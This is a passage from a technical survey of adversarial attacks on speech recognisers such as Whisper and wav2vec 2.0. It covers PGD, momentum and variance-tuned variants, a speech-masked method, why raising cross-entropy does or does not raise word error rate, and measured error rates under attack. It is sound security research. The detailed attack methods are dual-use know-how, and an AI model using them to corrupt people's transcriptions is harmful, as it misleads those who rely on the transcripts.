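where *g*ᵢ is the derivative for sample *i*. If no |δᵢ| may exceed ε, each product is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(*g*ᵢ). Holding back on a sample with a small derivative would save nothing, because the limit applies to each sample separately.

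Under the same approximation, the signed perturbation raises the loss by ε · Σᵢ|*g*ᵢ|. If each sample instead moves up or down by ε at random, the expected change in loss is zero and its typical size is ε · √(Σᵢ*g*ᵢ²). For 32,000 derivatives that roughly follow a normal distribution, the signed perturbation changes the loss by about 140 times as much as the random one typically does. This advantage shrinks if a few samples have most of the gradient, but it is large enough to explain why equally loud noise has so little effect. When Prescott and colleagues added uniform random noise within the same limits as their attacks, Whisper's WER rose by less than one percentage point, even at the largest limit.

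The last operation in the round is projection. Under an amplitude limit, it sets any sample of the perturbation outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearer end. If ε is 0.002 and α is 0.0005, a sample at 0.0018 with a positive derivative would move to 0.0023, and projection brings it back to 0.0020. Under an SNR limit, projection scales down the whole perturbation when its norm is too large. Olivier and Raj run PGD under both kinds of limit. For an SNR target, they compute a separate ε for each recording.

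The attack then recomputes the gradient at the new point, because the approximation holds only for small changes. It decodes the result normally to find the WER, but does not use the decoding in the optimisation.

Prescott and colleagues scale each recording to a peak amplitude of 1, start from random noise within the limit, and take 100 steps of size ε/40. After each step, they project the perturbation and clip the altered recording to the range from −1 to 1. A sample needs 80 steps to cross from one limit to the other, so 100 steps are enough. Olivier and Raj use larger steps of ε/10. In *MORE*, Gao and colleagues start from zero instead of noise, which also works because the cross-entropy, unlike WER, normally has a non-zero gradient at zero.

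PGD takes small uphill steps, so it could get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For each of several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the limit. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. The result is encouraging for speech but not conclusive, because their classifiers chose one label per image, while a speech loss combines many tokens over a much longer input. The experiment also measured only loss, and a perturbation with a slightly lower loss could still cause more word errors.

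### Momentum, neighbouring gradients and a speech mask

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced FGSM and argued that one step should be enough because neural networks behave almost linearly. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes *T* steps of size ε/*T* from the original input, so the perturbation can never exceed ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that PGD needs its projection because it starts from a random perturbation and does not restrict its step size in this way.

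More steps make an attack stronger against the model that supplies the gradients, but can make it weaker against others. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked an image network called Inception v3. A one-step attack fooled it on 72.3% of images, and an iterative attack fooled it on all of them. On a related network, Inception v4, the same altered images succeeded 28.2% of the time for the one-step attack and only 22.8% for the iterative one. They attribute this to the repeated steps following peculiarities of the first network.

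Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds momentum. It keeps a running total of the gradients,

*g*ₜ₊₁ = μ*g*ₜ + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁,

and takes the signed step from this total instead of from the latest gradient. Here ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Dividing by it stops one unusually large gradient from swamping the rest. The decay factor μ sets how much the past counts, and with μ = 0 the method is I-FGSM again.

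Suppose the normalised derivative for one sample alternates between +3 and −2 (in some small unit). Without momentum, the sample moves up, down, up and down, and ends where it began. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 1, 4 and 2, so the sample moves up all four times. Momentum follows the direction that dominates over several steps. In the same image experiment, momentum raised the attack's success rate against Inception v4 to 48.8%, and the attack still succeeded against Inception v3 on every image.

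Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, add information from around the current point. Their method, VMI-FGSM, draws *N* random points near the current input and computes

*v* = (average gradient at the *N* points) − (gradient at the current point).

They call this the gradient variance, although it is a difference between gradients, not a statistical variance. At the next step, the attack adds *v* to the new gradient before normalising it and adding it to the running total. If the attack used *v* at the point where it was computed, the current gradient would cancel and leave exactly the neighbourhood average. Because the attack uses *v* one step later, the result only approximates that average. If a sample's derivative is positive at one point but negative almost everywhere nearby, its update therefore tends to follow the negative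 derivatives.

This smoothing needs 21 gradients per step instead of one, because Wang and He use 20 neighbouring points. They draw the points from a range 1.5 times as wide as the perturbation limit. Adversarial images made with Inception v3 succeeded against Inception v4 71.7% of the time with their method, compared with 43.6% for momentum alone in the same tests. Success against Inception v3 itself was 100% with both methods, so the extra computation mainly helps attacks that go through a surrogate model.

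In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, Gao and colleagues apply both methods to audio and add one designed for speech, speech-aware gradient optimisation (SAGO). A voice activity detector first finds which parts of the recording contain speech. From this, SAGO builds a mask *M* with a 1 for every speech sample and a 0 for the rest, and multiplies the gradient by it:

δ ← Π[δ + α · sign(*M* ⊙ ∇J)].

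The symbol ⊙ means that each derivative is multiplied by the corresponding value of the mask. The result is zero outside speech, so those samples do not change. This is meant to concentrate the perturbation on the parts of the audio that every recogniser depends on, in the hope that it will also work on other models.

In the experiments, the detector trims non-speech only from the beginning and end of the recording, so the attack can still perturb pauses between words. The mask also makes the perturbation quieter overall. If silence at the two ends takes up a fifth of the recording, a perturbation that stays at the amplitude limit everywhere else has an SNR about 1 dB higher than one that also covers the silence. However, the mask makes SAGO somewhat less able to affect the transcript, because a Transformer encoder lets sound in a silent stretch affect the words elsewhere.

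Momentum, variance tuning and the mask change how the attack updates the perturbation, but all of these methods still try to increase the cross-entropy of the correct transcript. Differences in their WERs are therefore little evidence of whether cross-entropy is the right loss to use.

### Maximising the loss or minimising its negative

The word "descent" in the name of PGD can mislead, since the attack goes uphill. Mądry and colleagues describe it as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function", and the two descriptions are equivalent. If A = −J, then ∇A = −∇J, and

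δ + α · sign(∇J) = δ − α · sign(∇A).

An attacker can raise the cross-entropy by adding its signed gradient or by subtracting the signed gradient of its negative. *MORE*, by Gao and colleagues, defines the loss as minus the cross-entropy and subtracts its signed gradient. A targeted attack instead tries to lower the cross-entropy computed for the attacker's chosen sentence, which makes that sentence more probable.

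The 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues mixes the two conventions. It defines the adversarial loss as the negative of the cross-entropy and states that the attack minimises it, but the printed updates for SAGO, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM all add the signed gradient of that loss, which would make the correct transcript more probable. In the three-token example, a first step in that direction would raise the correct token's probability from 67% to 77% and lower the cross-entropy from 0.41 to 0.26. The paper's attacks raised WER sharply, to 100% in some cases, so the code almost certainly increased the cross-entropy and the error is in the printed formulas.

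## Why raising cross-entropy raises word error rate, and when it does not

An attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy makes the correct transcript less probable. This does not always make the recogniser's output worse, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct tokens, while the output also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives. In *MORE*, Gao and colleagues write that pushing the model towards incorrect tokens "directly correlates with an increase in the ultimate WER", but they neither derive nor measure this. Part of the claim can be proved, since a high enough loss guarantees at least one error. The proof does not cover the further errors that occur when an attack ruins a whole sentence, and the explanation for those combines plausible mechanisms with observation.

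### How much loss one error takes

Suppose the decoder searches exactly, meaning that it always returns the most probable of all possible transcripts. The probabilities of all transcripts add up to 1, so if the correct one has more than half, no other can match it. A perturbation can therefore cause an error only if it brings P(*y* | *x*) down to 1/2 or below, which means a total loss of at least

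−ln(1/2) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The 0.69 threshold is easy to exceed because it applies to the loss summed over the whole transcript. The clean LibriSpeech transcripts in Gao and colleagues' tests average about 22 tokens. If the model gives each of 22 correct tokens a probability of 96%, the total loss is 0.90, and the correct transcript has a probability of 41%. Any wrong transcript has a probability of at most 4%, because the first token that differs from the correct transcript has a probability of at most 4%. A loss of at least 0.69 is therefore necessary for an error but far from sufficient.

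The bound mostly holds for encoder-decoder models even though real decoders don't search exactly. P(*y* | *x*) is a product of token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so if the product is above 1/2, every factor is too. Each correct token is then more probable than any alternative, and greedy decoding outputs it. Beam search also keeps the correct prefix at the top of its list, since all competing prefixes together have less than half of the probability. The exception is software that ranks finished candidates by their average log-probability per token instead of the total. A correct ten-token transcript with a probability of 0.51 averages −0.067 per token, so it ranks below a forty-token loop with a probability of only 0.1, which averages −0.058.

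CTC models break the bound in a simpler way. *CTCDecoder*, a project page from FRDCSA, gives an example with two frames, where "a" has a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in each frame. The alignments that collapse to "a" have a total probability of 0.64. Greedy decoding takes the most probable label in each frame, so it gets two blanks and returns an empty text, which has a probability of only 0.36. If "a" is correct, the loss is 0.45 and the WER is 100%. A beam search that adds up the alignments' probabilities returns "a".

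For an attacker, it is more useful to know when an error becomes certain. The highest of *V* probabilities can't be lower than their average, 1/*V*. A token with a probability below 1/*V*, and so a loss above ln *V*, can't be the greedy choice. Nafez and colleagues put Whisper's vocabulary at more than 50,000 tokens. The logarithm of 50,000 is 10.8, and a few thousand extra tokens would add less than 0.1 to it. For a single token, with the correct earlier tokens as context, this gives:

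| Loss on the token | Probability | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.69 | Above 50% | Always this token |
| 0.69 to 10.8 | 50% to 0.002% | Depends on the strongest rival |
| Above 10.8 | Below 0.002% | Never this token |

Over a very wide range of cross-entropy values, the loss does not determine whether a classifier is right. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two cases. In the first, the correct class has a probability slightly above 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of classes, and the other classes have nearly equal probabilities just below that. In the second, the correct class has a probability just under 0.5 and a single rival has just over 0.5. With 50,000 classes, the classifier is right in the first case despite a loss of almost 10.8, and wrong in the second with a loss of about 0.69. An attacker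 who chose between them by maximizing cross-entropy would pick the first, which causes no error.

With a fixed vocabulary of *V* tokens, the loss on a correctly predicted token cannot exceed ln *V*. Robey and colleagues write that the loss can become arbitrarily large without any error, but for a single token this requires the number of classes to grow, as it does in their example. The total loss on a 22-token transcript could still reach almost 238 with every token correct.

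An attack is unlikely to produce such an even spread. The gradient raises each rival's score in proportion to its probability, so a rival that is slightly ahead tends to gain a larger lead. A spoken word also has a few similar-sounding rivals, not 50,000 equally likely ones. This is a tendency rather than a guarantee, because the attack can't move the scores freely through the audio.

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the number of token errors, up to a constant. When the correct token isn't the model's top prediction, its loss is at least 0.69, so the number of such errors can't exceed the total loss divided by 0.69. This bound is useful for training because lowering the loss lowers the maximum possible number of errors. An attacker raises the loss, which raises this maximum but doesn't guarantee any particular number of errors.

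A somewhat different guarantee covers a recogniser that draws its transcript at random according to its probabilities. Suppose different token sequences always give different words. Every wrong transcript then has at least one word error, so the expected number of errors, which Prabhavalkar and colleagues used in training, satisfies

Σ P(*y*′ | *x*) · W(*y*′, *y*) ≥ 1 − P(*y* | *x*) = 1 − e^(−J),

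where the sum runs over all transcripts *y*′ and J is the total loss. This lower bound is half an error at a loss of 0.69 and 0.95 errors at a loss of 3. It then stalls: raising the loss from 3 to 300 adds only another twentieth of an error. In a ten-word sentence, the guaranteed expected WER never gets past 10%.

The bound also depends on the assumption about token sequences. If a perturbation moves probability from "off" to "Off", the loss rises but no word changes after normalisation. To repair the bound, we have to replace P(*y* | *x*) with the total probability of all token sequences that normalise to the correct words. Similarly, exceeding the ln *V* threshold guarantees a different token but not necessarily a different word.

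### From one error to a ruined transcript

The structure of the loss partly explains why an attack on a small Whisper model can leave hardly a word intact, which none of these bounds explains. Cross-entropy has a term for every token, and the gradient pushes against all of them at once. It keeps pushing after the first word is wrong, even though that one error already makes the transcript incorrect.

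With signed steps, maximizing cross-entropy J has no advantage over maximizing the one-error guarantee 1 − e^(−J), even though the guarantee barely changes once J is large. The gradient of 1 − e^(−J) is the gradient of J multiplied by the positive number e^(−J), so both gradients have the same sign at every audio sample. PGD would therefore compute the same perturbation from either objective, apart from rounding. Any damage beyond the guarantee must come from how the model responds to this direction of change.

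As Gao and colleagues argue, errors are easy to cause because there are so many wrong transcripts. Badly wrong transcripts also far outnumber slightly wrong ones. A ten-token transcript has about 500,000 variants with exactly one token replaced, and about 10⁴⁷ with all ten replaced. If a perturbation spread probability over these variants at random, every token in the output would almost certainly be wrong.

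But a perturbation doesn't spread probability at random across those 10⁴⁷ sequences, most of which are nonsense that the decoder would never output. The correct token can also remain the most probable if many rivals split the probability it loses. The number of possible sequences is therefore a good explanation for why an untargeted attack finds some error so quickly, but a much weaker one for how many errors follow.

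An encoder-decoder model also predicts each token from its own earlier output, so one error can cause others. Teacher forcing and greedy decoding start with the same audio and context, so they give the same probabilities at the first position. If the correct token is the most probable, greedy decoding outputs it, and the contexts still match at the next position. Greedy decoding therefore makes its first mistake at the first position where the loss calculation gives another token a higher probability than the correct one.

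The teacher-forced loss is computed from the correct preceding words, so it no longer describes the decoder's behavior once the decoder outputs a wrong word, such as "burn" for "turn", and continues from it. The model may recover and write "burn the lights off now", with a WER of 20%. It may also make serious errors at later words where the teacher-forced loss was low.

Nafez and colleagues use this feedback to explain Whisper's repetition loops. Gao and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on text generation, explain that once a probable sentence is in the context, the model is more likely to generate it again, and each repetition strengthens this effect. When the damaged audio carries too little information, the decoder can instead rely on what it has learned about ordinary text, as with the Portuguese subtitle credit. Nafez and colleagues consider this particularly dangerous because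 readers see no sign of the error in a fluent transcript.

A CTC model doesn't feed its earlier outputs back into later predictions, and according to Nafez and colleagues, its errors stay within the corrupted part of the recording. Yet the CTC models they tested also had WERs above 100%, so an attack can ruin a transcript without this feedback. In a CTC model, the loss depends on every letter, and one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If each letter of a five-letter word has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, the word is wrong about two-thirds of the time.

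Sample transcripts from Gao and colleagues illustrate how these attacks change Whisper's output. For "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character", the PGD attack produces "of Rutland who tried before gallopy was ventenies for contemporary priorath probes." The transcript from the momentum attack, MI-FGSM, begins with "and Rutland tied", and the one from SAGO, which perturbs only the speech, begins with "the Rolling Tide". Both are recognisable mishearings of "Roman type". Near the position of "printers", the three attacks produce "ventenies", "ventilence" and "ventilators".

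These errors look more like damage to the sound of each word, as one would expect from a loss that acts on every token, than like a decoder that made one mistake and then ignored the audio. A runaway decoder would be unlikely to produce such similar words in the middle of a sentence under three different perturbations, and it would fall back on fluent text, not "gallopy" and "priorath". There are also signs of a decoder ignoring the audio, since SAGO's output continues "For more on our latest", which sounds like a stock phrase from a broadcast.

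In a longer sample, too, the decoder still seems to follow the altered sound after writing dozens of mostly wrong tokens. Near the end of a 31-word sentence about medieval craftsmen, the speaker says "be a part". In roughly the same place, PGD gives "beat if lag", SAGO "be a flag", VMI-FGSM "beat up flag" and MI-FGSM "beat up fog". Gao and colleagues picked these samples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common either pattern is.

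### Higher loss with fewer errors

The loss can also rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose a sentence has ten words, each a single token, and, for simplicity, that the probabilities don't depend on earlier tokens. One perturbation lowers the probability of one correct token to 10⁻⁹ and leaves the other nine at 0.99. Another lowers all ten to 0.2, and at each position a wrong token has probability 0.5.

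| | One word lost completely | Ten words lost narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 20.8 | 16.1 |
| Mean loss per token | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| WER with greedy decoding | 10% | 100% |
| Expected WER with random sampling | 11% | 80% |

An attacker who compares cross-entropy losses would keep the perturbation that causes an error in one word and discard the one that causes errors in all ten. Expected WER correctly ranks the second perturbation as more damaging.

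The mismatch arises because the logarithm is unbounded as the probability approaches zero. Once another token becomes more probable than the correct one, the word adds one error to WER, and further drops in the correct token's probability add no more errors for that word. The loss still grows by 2.3 for every tenfold drop. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the loss for that one token is 20.7, more than the ten narrow losses combined.

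The gradient has a related bias, since its magnitude with respect to a correct token's score shrinks as the model becomes more confident in that token. The magnitude is almost 1 for the token at 10⁻⁹ and only 0.01 for each token at 0.99. In the sentence with one lost word, that word therefore accounts for about 92% of the total magnitude across the correct tokens' scores, and the nine words that could still raise the WER share the remaining 8%.

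This can send the attack in a useless direction. Suppose that increasing one audio sample would lower the lost word's score by 1 unit and raise a confident word's score by 50 units. Counting only these two scores, the lost word contributes +1 to the derivative of the loss and the confident word contributes −0.01 × 50 = −0.5. The sum is positive, so the attack increases the sample, which further lowers the score of a word that is already wrong and makes a correct word harder to change.

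At the start of an attack, when most tokens are confidently correct, the weak gradient hinders it less than one might expect. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the steps are full size even if the model assigns 99% probability to every correct token. The relative sizes of the tokens' gradients determine the direction of each step. The least certain words therefore have the most influence on the first steps, and they continue to dominate after the model starts to get them wrong.

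Attacks on image segmentation can also raise cross-entropy without causing many new errors. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so one perturbation has to change many decisions, at least 100,000 per image by the count in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023). That paper explains that with cross-entropy, misclassified pixels have the largest gradients and in the worst case stop the attack from changing the model's predictions for pixels it still classifies correctly. *TsallisPGD* (2026) adds that a rise in the mean loss may largely reflect a few pixels that the model already gets wrong. According to *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (2023), the paper that introduced SegPGD, an earlier method, attributed the large number of steps that PGD needs on such models to this imbalance.

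One remedy is to ignore the decisions that the attack has already made wrong. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) sets a pixel's loss to zero once the model gives a wrong class a probability of at least 75%. This threshold leaves a margin because the attack keeps changing the image to affect other pixels, which could make a barely misclassified pixel correct again. In the ten-word example, if the model gave the wrong alternative to the already misrecognized word a probability of at least 75%, this rule would drop that word from the loss, and the gradient would come only from the other nine.

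It is uncertain how far this carries over to speech. A transcript has a few dozen tokens, compared with 100,000 pixels in an image. In an encoder-decoder model, an early wrong word can also cause errors in the words after it, whereas a misclassified pixel doesn't affect the predictions for other pixels. Continuing to raise the loss on that word may therefore not be entirely wasted. CTC models lack this feedback, so they are closer to segmentation models, and the bias probably matters more for them.

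### What a consistency guarantee would provide

Learning theorists call a surrogate loss consistent if a model that minimises it, averaged over the data, also minimises the measure that people care about. Cisse and colleagues consider consistency well established for classification. They write that the usual surrogates for speech recognition, such as the CTC loss, have no known guarantee of consistency, and that one can expect at best a high positive correlation with the error rate.

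The most probable transcript isn't always the one with the fewest expected errors. Suppose a recording is ambiguous, and the speaker said "I scream" with probability 0.4, "ice cream" with probability 0.3 and "ice creams" with probability 0.3. A model that minimises cross-entropy perfectly will learn these probabilities, and its decoder will pick "I scream", which has 1.2 expected word errors. "Ice cream" has only 1.1, because it is one word away from "ice creams". *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) reports that when the decoder takes the highest-scoring output, the negative log-probability of the whole output is generally not a consistent loss for structured outputs such as sentences.

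Theorists have since found losses that do better. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) mentions two older ones, the probit and ramp losses, which are consistent but not convex, so an optimiser may not find their minimum. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) constructs smooth losses for structured outputs and proves that the gap between a model's error and the lowest possible error is at most proportional to the gap between its surrogate loss and the lowest possible surrogate loss. The proof assumes a family of models that can produce any scores. It covers only the losses the paper constructs, so it provides no guarantee for CTC loss or for Whisper's cross-entropy.

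Even a consistent loss might not help an attacker much. Consistency concerns the minimum of an average over many recordings, with the model free to change, while the attacker looks for a maximum on one recording, with the model fixed. The definition therefore doesn't support Cisse and colleagues' claim that an attacker who worsens a consistent surrogate can expect to worsen the real measure. Cross-entropy is the standard, well-founded loss for classification, yet an attacker who relies on it still goes wrong in the two cases from Robey and colleagues.

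An attacker needs a quantity that never exceeds the number of errors, so that raising it to five guarantees at least five errors. Houdini, the loss proposed by Cisse and colleagues, never exceeds the error measure. For a single classification, Robey and colleagues get an exact equivalent of the error. They maximise the lead of each wrong class over the correct one in turn and keep the result with the largest lead, which is an error if the lead is positive. This takes nine optimisations per image on their ten-class dataset. For the same exactness in speech, an attacker would need one optimisation for every possible wrong transcript.

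Theoretical results on training against attacks are mixed. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions about the family of models, the convex losses commonly used in such training can't have any useful guarantee of the kind it studies. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) shows that, with two classes, optimal attacks on a classifier that minimises the surrogate under attack are also optimal attacks on one that minimises the error under attack. This second result concerns the best possible classifiers for withstanding attacks, whereas Whisper is a fixed network with an enormous number of possible outputs. Neither result therefore settles what happens when an attacker raises Whisper's loss.

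### Measurements

That leaves the high positive correlation that Cisse and colleagues hoped for, which researchers could measure. Papers on speech attacks report surprisingly little evidence about it. Olivier and Raj maximise the cross-entropy but report only the resulting WER, and Gao and colleagues don't print loss values next to their error rates either. No published work appears to record both the loss and the WER at every step of an attack on a speech recogniser.

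Several experiments show that raising the loss causes the errors. Gao and colleagues' full attack first raises the cross-entropy and then lengthens the transcript. On one set of recordings at 35 dB, it gave a WER of 90.85%, compared with 5.34% on clean audio. Without the cross-entropy stage, WER fell to 27.58%. With only the part that encourages repetition, it was 6.97%, although the outputs were still more than ten times their normal length. The scoring cuts off the excess text, so this last figure mostly reflects the opening words. Perturbations under the same amplitude limit therefore left those words almost unchanged when they were optimized only to encourage repetition.

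*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found something similar with a different kind of attack, which alters a recording's acoustic features and then converts them back into sound. Without the part of the objective that targets the recogniser, WER was 6.6%, close to the rate on clean audio. These experiments compare attacks with and without the loss, so they can't show whether doubling the loss doubles the errors, or whether the last hundred steps of an attack cause new word errors or only lower the probability of correct words the recogniser already misses.

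Nafez and colleagues come closer to showing a graded relationship. They fine-tuned models to resist attacks, then measured how far each perturbation moved a model's internal representation of a Polish recording. Recordings whose representations moved farther tended to have higher character error rates. But this distance is a different measure from cross-entropy, and a trend across recordings may not hold during an attack on a single recording.

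The missing experiment would take little extra compute. At each step, the attacker already has the teacher-forced probabilities, which give both the loss and the number of correct tokens that are no longer the top choice. Decoding the audio normally at the same step would give the WER. If the loss kept rising while the number of displaced tokens stayed the same, the attack would be raising the loss mainly on words that are already wrong. If the WER rose well above what the displaced tokens could account for, the decoder's own mistakes would be causing much of the increase.

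## How much white-box attacks raise word error rate

Olivier and Raj published the first measurements on Whisper, attacking 75 LibriSpeech recordings with 200 steps of PGD. At an SNR of 40 dB, WER rose from 3.4% to 87.8% for tiny.en, the smallest English-only model, and from 1.6% to 34.1% for the large model. They summarise the increases at 40 dB as 35 to 89 percentage points, although the large model's figures differ by only 32.5 points. At 35 dB, they report increases of 48 to 99 points across the Whisper models. Limiting the perturbation's amplitude at each sample instead of the SNR worked as well or better, even with a limit of 0.0015.

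### Ordinary noise of the same strength

In the same experiment, white noise at 0 dB, which is as strong as the speech, gave the large model a WER of 32.6%. The 40 dB perturbation raised WER slightly more with one ten-thousandth of the energy. Noise as loud as the speech also hides some speech sounds from human listeners, but the perturbation is far too faint to do this, so its effect must come from how the network responds to it.

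Olivier and Raj compared Whisper with models of similar architecture trained on less audio, of the same kind as the test recordings. Whisper was considerably more robust to white noise but no more robust to untargeted attacks. Its large and varied training set therefore seems to have helped with average disturbances but not with the worst ones.

Prescott and colleagues give the cleanest comparison because they applied the same amplitude limits to uniform random noise and to PGD. They used 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, which had WERs of 5.3% and 3.9% on clean audio.

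| Amplitude limit | Whisper, random noise | Whisper, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, random noise | wav2vec 2.0, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 5.3% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 82.1% | 4.4% | 23.2% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

The smallest limit, 0.0001, lets each sample move by about three of the 65,536 levels in a 16-bit audio file. Even so, PGD added 1.5 points to Whisper's WER and 1.8 points to wav2vec 2.0's.

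The perturbation is probably easy to hear at the larger limits, which makes those results less interesting. Prescott and colleagues estimated sound quality with PESQ, a software measure on which the untouched recordings scored 4.64. Recordings altered by the Whisper attack scored 4.12 at a limit of 0.001 and 1.59 at 0.02. The row for 0.001 is therefore the best evidence that a faint perturbation can do serious harm. Random noise had nearly the same PESQ score as PGD at every limit, so poorer sound quality can't explain the difference in WER between them.

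Everyday sounds at these levels are just as harmless as random noise. In a 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues added white noise, babble, music and natural sounds to recordings at 30 and 35 dB. They tested two Whisper models and three sizes of Speech2Text (S2T), another family of encoder-decoder recognisers. On LibriSpeech, no kind of noise changed any model's WER by more than 0.33 points. Whisper-tiny's WER rose from 5.95% to at most 6.25%, whereas PGD at the same nominal levels raised it above 92%.

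The same five values at 30 dB appear for white noise on LibriSpeech, babble on LibriSpeech, and white noise on LJ-Speech, a collection of recordings by a single reader. Two of these three rows were almost certainly copied by mistake. The results at 35 dB and those for music and natural sounds don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

### Larger models resist more

In *MORE*, Gao and colleagues attacked five sizes of Whisper, using 500 recordings from each of the two collections. PGD, one of the methods they compared with their own, produced these WERs:

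| Whisper model | Clean, LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech, 35 dB | LibriSpeech, 30 dB | LJ-Speech, 35 dB | LJ-Speech, 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 6.7% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| base | 4.9% | 88.7% | 93.9% | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| small | 3.6% | 75.2% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 86.1% |
| medium | 3.0% | 64.8% | 78.8% | 65.1% | 79.5% |
| large | 3.0% | 33.3% | 47.9% | 26.5% | 42.9% |

WER under attack falls with every increase in model size, in all four columns. It drops most from medium to large, although these two models are equally accurate on clean LibriSpeech recordings. Accuracy on clean audio is therefore a poor guide to how well a model withstands an attack.

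The large model's advantage depends on the size of the perturbation. Going from 35 to 30 dB makes the perturbation about 1.8 times larger in amplitude. On LibriSpeech, this raised the WER of the tiny model, which already transcribed few words correctly, by three points and the large model's by almost 15. The gap between them shrank from 60 points to 48.

The attack also causes different kinds of errors in the tiny and large models. At 35 dB on LibriSpeech, it lengthened the tiny model's average transcript from 22 tokens to 35, while the large model's stayed at 22. The large model's errors must therefore be mostly wrong words, or missing words balanced by extra ones, and the model seldom kept adding words past the end of the sentence. Gao and colleagues cut each output to the length of the reference before scoring it, so the published WERs don't reflect most of this difference.

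The large model's WER of 33% understates what an attacker could achieve at that level, since the full two-stage MORE attack reached 53.7% under the same limit. Gao and colleagues list one set of attack settings for all five model sizes, so a larger model may need more steps. A low WER under a single attack therefore doesn't show that a model is safe.

Larger size helped less in the S2T models. On LJ-Speech, Gao and colleagues report a WER of 100% under PGD for all three sizes, at both 30 and 35 dB. On LibriSpeech, only the large version at 35 dB had a lower WER, 79.6%. All three were more accurate than Whisper-tiny and Whisper-base on clean LibriSpeech recordings.

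### The choice of optimiser matters little for Whisper

Momentum, variance tuning and the speech mask were designed to make perturbations work on models the attacker can't inspect. When the attacker has the model's weights, they add little to plain PGD. *MORE* reports results for these three methods and PGD on five models, two collections and two perturbation levels, which gives 20 comparisons. The four methods' WERs were never more than ten points apart, while going from the tiny to the large model lowered WER by about 50 to 70 points. PGD gave the highest WER in 12 of the 20 cases.

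This is expected, since a white-box attack benefits from exploiting the network's peculiarities. VMI-FGSM was the best method against Whisper-base in all four comparisons, by two to five points. But it computes many more gradients per step than PGD, so a fair comparison would give PGD many more steps.

SAGO, the method with the speech mask, had the lowest WER in all ten comparisons on LJ-Speech. On LibriSpeech, its WER was usually within two points of PGD's. The mask can only reduce the set of perturbations available to an attacker who already has exact gradients, and a comparison at equal amplitude limits does not account for SAGO's perturbation being quieter.

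The choice of attack mattered much more for S2T. In the 2024 results of Gao and colleagues, the medium S2T model on LJ-Speech at 35 dB had a WER of 100% under PGD, 93% under MI-FGSM, 69% under VMI-FGSM and 58% under SAGO. PGD, the simplest method, had the highest or joint highest white-box WER for all five models on both collections at 35 dB.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested a range of attacks on several kinds of recogniser and found that the attacks' relative strengths varied considerably between recognisers. They warn against blindly trusting the results of some attacks. The small differences between optimisers in *MORE* are results for Whisper only, and may not hold for other architectures.

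### Other recognisers and a speech language model

The highest WERs come from the tests in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic by Nafez and colleagues. At their 27 dB limit, they ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum and halved the step size whenever the loss had not improved for ten steps. Their recordings come from Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud on their own equipment. These are the WERs before and after the attack:

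| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 15.3% → 118.1% | 22.2% → 147.9% | 38.4% → 164.2% |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 13.4% → 128.0% | 16.9% → 158.6% | 37.2% → 158.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 18.8% → 102.0% | 30.0% → 117.2% | 35.0% → 124.9% |
| MMS-1B | 12.9% → 104.7% | 19.8% → 171.0% | 34.1% → 136.4% |

Whisper-medium did no better in two further languages, with a WER of 132.9% in Finnish and 157.7% in Vietnamese. The turbo model, a faster version of large-v3 with most of its decoder removed, shows none of the resistance that the large model showed in *MORE*. It had a higher WER than the medium model in Polish and Portuguese.

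Part of the difference from *MORE* comes from method, because these scores have no cap and the perturbation is stronger than in the English tests. The models may also be easier to attack on these recordings. They make many more errors on them before any attack, which suggests that they have lower confidence in the words they get right, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change a word. The perturbations may also be faintly audible. Nafez and colleagues measured a PESQ of 3.0 on about four hours of altered Polish speech and attribute the loss of quality mainly to a faint hiss in the pauses. The software's estimate of intelligibility stayed at 0.97 out of 1.

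The two CTC models in this table, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS-1B, are relevant to a disagreement in the literature. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a benchmark of many recognisers, found that wav2vec models were the most robust to attacks computed for each recording, in both Spanish and English, although they were mediocre under ordinary disturbances. Whisper, Canary and Parakeet (the last two are Nvidia model families) performed best under ordinary disturbances, but Canary and Parakeet were highly vulnerable to attack. The results of Prescott and colleagues agree, since wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 17.4% and Whisper 76.8% at the same limit.

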